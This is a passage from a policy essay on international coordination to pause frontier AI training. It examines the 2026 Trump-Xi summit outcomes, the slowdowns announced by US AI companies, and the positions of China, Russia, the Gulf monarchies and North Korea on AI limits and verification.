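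| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | Only that AI should stay under human control | A definition of "major" and any means of verification |
| Limits on training or releasing models | None | None | The whole subject |

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. This is a reason to doubt that the arrangements would last long after either leaves office. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so tariffs will probably take up much of the meeting.

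### Two American companies slow down

Companies sent the clearest costly signals of 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing a precautionary slowdown in AI development. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also slowed his company's work that month and wrote that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. On 23 September Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Amodei asked the council to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways for governments to check one another's commitments.

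Beijing had reasons to discount these announcements. Neither company speaks for the US government, and Trump told reporters that same month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Chinese officials could not check how much either company had slowed. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, so Beijing could expect Anthropic to speed up again if China came close.

China did not announce a slowdown in return. Xi offered dialogue in Washington, and the published results of the summit put no limit on Chinese developers. Before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators had attributed U.S. interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

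Beijing's silence is only weak evidence against its sincerity. A government that wanted only to catch up would have kept quiet and used the extra time, but so might one that feared AI and could not verify the American slowdown.

An authoritarian government has reciprocated a unilateral pause before. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Less than two months later, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But Kennedy could commit his government, and both sides could detect atmospheric tests from abroad. An American president could find out whether Beijing would reciprocate on AI by announcing a short pause in one kind of training and offering to let Chinese experts verify it, but Trump has shown no wish to do this.

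### Russia

Russia has been more opposed than China to UN resolutions on military AI. In November 2023 a UN committee voted by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The resolution did little more than express concern and ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Russia voted against it, and China abstained. When the General Assembly passed a similar resolution in December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed it. The United States supported both resolutions, but in 2025 it voted with Russia against the next one.

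Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough and opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It prefers to discuss them in Geneva, where decisions require consensus, so it can block any it dislikes. Its army also has an immediate use for them, since both sides in Ukraine are adding AI to drones so they can keep flying when jamming cuts their link to a pilot.

Putin worries mainly about other countries' AI. In 2017 he told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and in 2023 he warned against a Western monopoly. Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* that he offered at the three-way summit in Shenzhen to strengthen international cooperation on AI governance. He gives up little by offering this, because Russia has no frontier developer to restrain, and a limit on American and Chinese models would stop Russia falling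 further behind. Wanting to avoid surprises from foreign states therefore gives Putin a reason to support such a limit, whether or not he fears losing control of AI himself.

The United States and China could begin a pause on frontier training without Russia, because sanctions restrict its access to chips. They would need Russia's cooperation later if better algorithms let a smaller cluster train a dangerous model, or if another country's developers moved their work to Russian data centres. Russia's cooperation already matters for nuclear weapons. Sun wants to extend the 2024 statement on human control to Russia, Britain and France. Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Cold War system for ordering a retaliatory strike after an attack has killed its leaders.

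### The Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia both signed the Bletchley Declaration and abstained in the 2023 vote on autonomous weapons. Neither has a frontier developer, but both are building data centres where others could train frontier models. In 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. That November, the United States allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Either purchase would far exceed the size at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would require monitoring.

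Hereditary rulers have treated AI mainly as an industry that could replace oil, though in theory they have more reason than most to care about its long-term dangers. They have given up nothing that would show they fear losing control of it. They have, however, made concessions to get American technology. G42, an Emirati AI company, removed Chinese equipment from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This shows the Emirates will accept limits in exchange for chips and investment, which may be enough for an agreement.

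A pause would need the Gulf states' cooperation, because a developer facing limits at home could otherwise rent computing power there. The United States can demand inspections as a condition of each chip licence, and American companies will run some of the data centres. The November restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies already use this kind of control. That control will weaken if China starts to export good enough chips, and Washington would then need Beijing to impose the same conditions.

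### North Korea

Kim Jong Un has shown no public sign of fearing AI itself, though North Korea is the authoritarian state most determined to avoid surprises and keeps nearly all its citizens off the global internet. In 2025 he oversaw tests of attack drones equipped with AI and called the technology a top priority for the armed forces. His regime is poor, isolated and expects a foreign attack, so it has much to gain from cheap autonomous weapons. It also has no frontier AI programme to give up in return for concessions.

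The United States and China could pause frontier training without North Korea's signature, because North Korea cannot buy or make enough advanced chips to compete. They would still have to keep it from getting finished models. It can already download the open models that Chinese companies publish, and it might steal others. American investigators blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and a group able to do that might also be able to steal a model's weights. If the two powers did try to stop North Korea together, as Tegmark hopes, China could do more than most governments to cut off the hackers, because North Korea's main internet connections run through China and Russia.
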